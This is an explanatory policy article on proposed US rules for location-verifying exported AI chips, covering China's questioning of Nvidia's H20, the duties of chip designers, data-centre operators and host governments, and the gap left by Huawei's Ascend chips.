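On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the company designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing has an interest in promoting Chinese chips, so its questions aren't good evidence of a hidden function, but they show how a tracking requirement can affect sales before it becomes law.

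Foreign customers may also worry that location checks will later be used to control their chips. Before the Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. According to Infobae, he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect. This would solve the problem of silent chips, since a chip that couldn't prove its licence wouldn't work properly. It would also give the United States the power over foreign data centres that the Act's current text disclaims. Supporters are right that the Act requires no kill switch, but a buyer who plans to use the chips for five years has reason to want further assurance.

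### What designers, operators and governments would have to do

Alphabet already tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet designs the chips and runs the data centres, so it can order its employees to install the software and look for missing hardware. An exported Nvidia GPU may be in a server built by a Taiwanese company, owned by a Singaporean one and housed in a Malaysian company's data centre, and Nvidia can't give those companies' employees the same orders.

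The designer has to give each chip a secret key, write firmware that signs the timed replies, and keep both secure for as long as people use the chip. The designer also has to tell the regulator which replies are genuine and which chips it has replaced under warranty. American designers can do most of this themselves, and the Act would give them a legal reason to do it.

Operators have to install the software, let the landmark's messages through their firewalls, and report repairs and sales. A neocloud that wants more GPUs next year has a strong incentive to cooperate, but its customers may object to any new connection to their servers. The designer can put these duties in the sales contract, but it may have no contract with a company that bought the servers second-hand.

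Host governments have to allow landmarks, data transfers and visits by inspectors. Some have privacy laws or require companies to keep data in the country. The June text requires the Commerce Department to explain how its rules would apply in these countries and to be flexible if necessary. For example, a Malaysian agency could run the landmarks and tell BIS only which chips had failed the location check. BIS would have to trust that agency, even though the Malaysian government also wants companies to keep investing in data centres there.

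The importing country's help matters most after a chip fails a check. American officials can block the owner's future purchases, but only local police can search a warehouse without the owner's consent.

### Chips whose designers won't take part

Huawei has no reason to let the United States track its Ascend processors, and it controls their firmware. This makes little difference to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, but it matters more for tracking all the world's advanced AI chips, because SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. Outsiders would have to rely on inspections, which need the consent of the Chinese government, or on estimates from factory output and electricity use.

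The United States could refuse to let designers export chips that lack a mechanism for proving their location, but only if US law covers those chips. Because the Act exempts foundries, it would not require TSMC to check that a customer's chip had such a mechanism, which removes one possible way to enforce the requirement. A front company like Sophgo could promise to add the mechanism in firmware and never do so. BIS could still stop the order for other reasons under the foundry rule.

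Untracked foreign chips could also weaken the tracking requirement for American ones. The June text lets the Commerce Department waive the Act if the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and go against national security interests, and if the department's existing powers haven't dealt with a large enough volume of the foreign chips that the Act doesn't cover. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. If data centres in Southeast Asia began to buy Ascend chips to avoid being tracked, Nvidia could use those orders to argue for a waiver.
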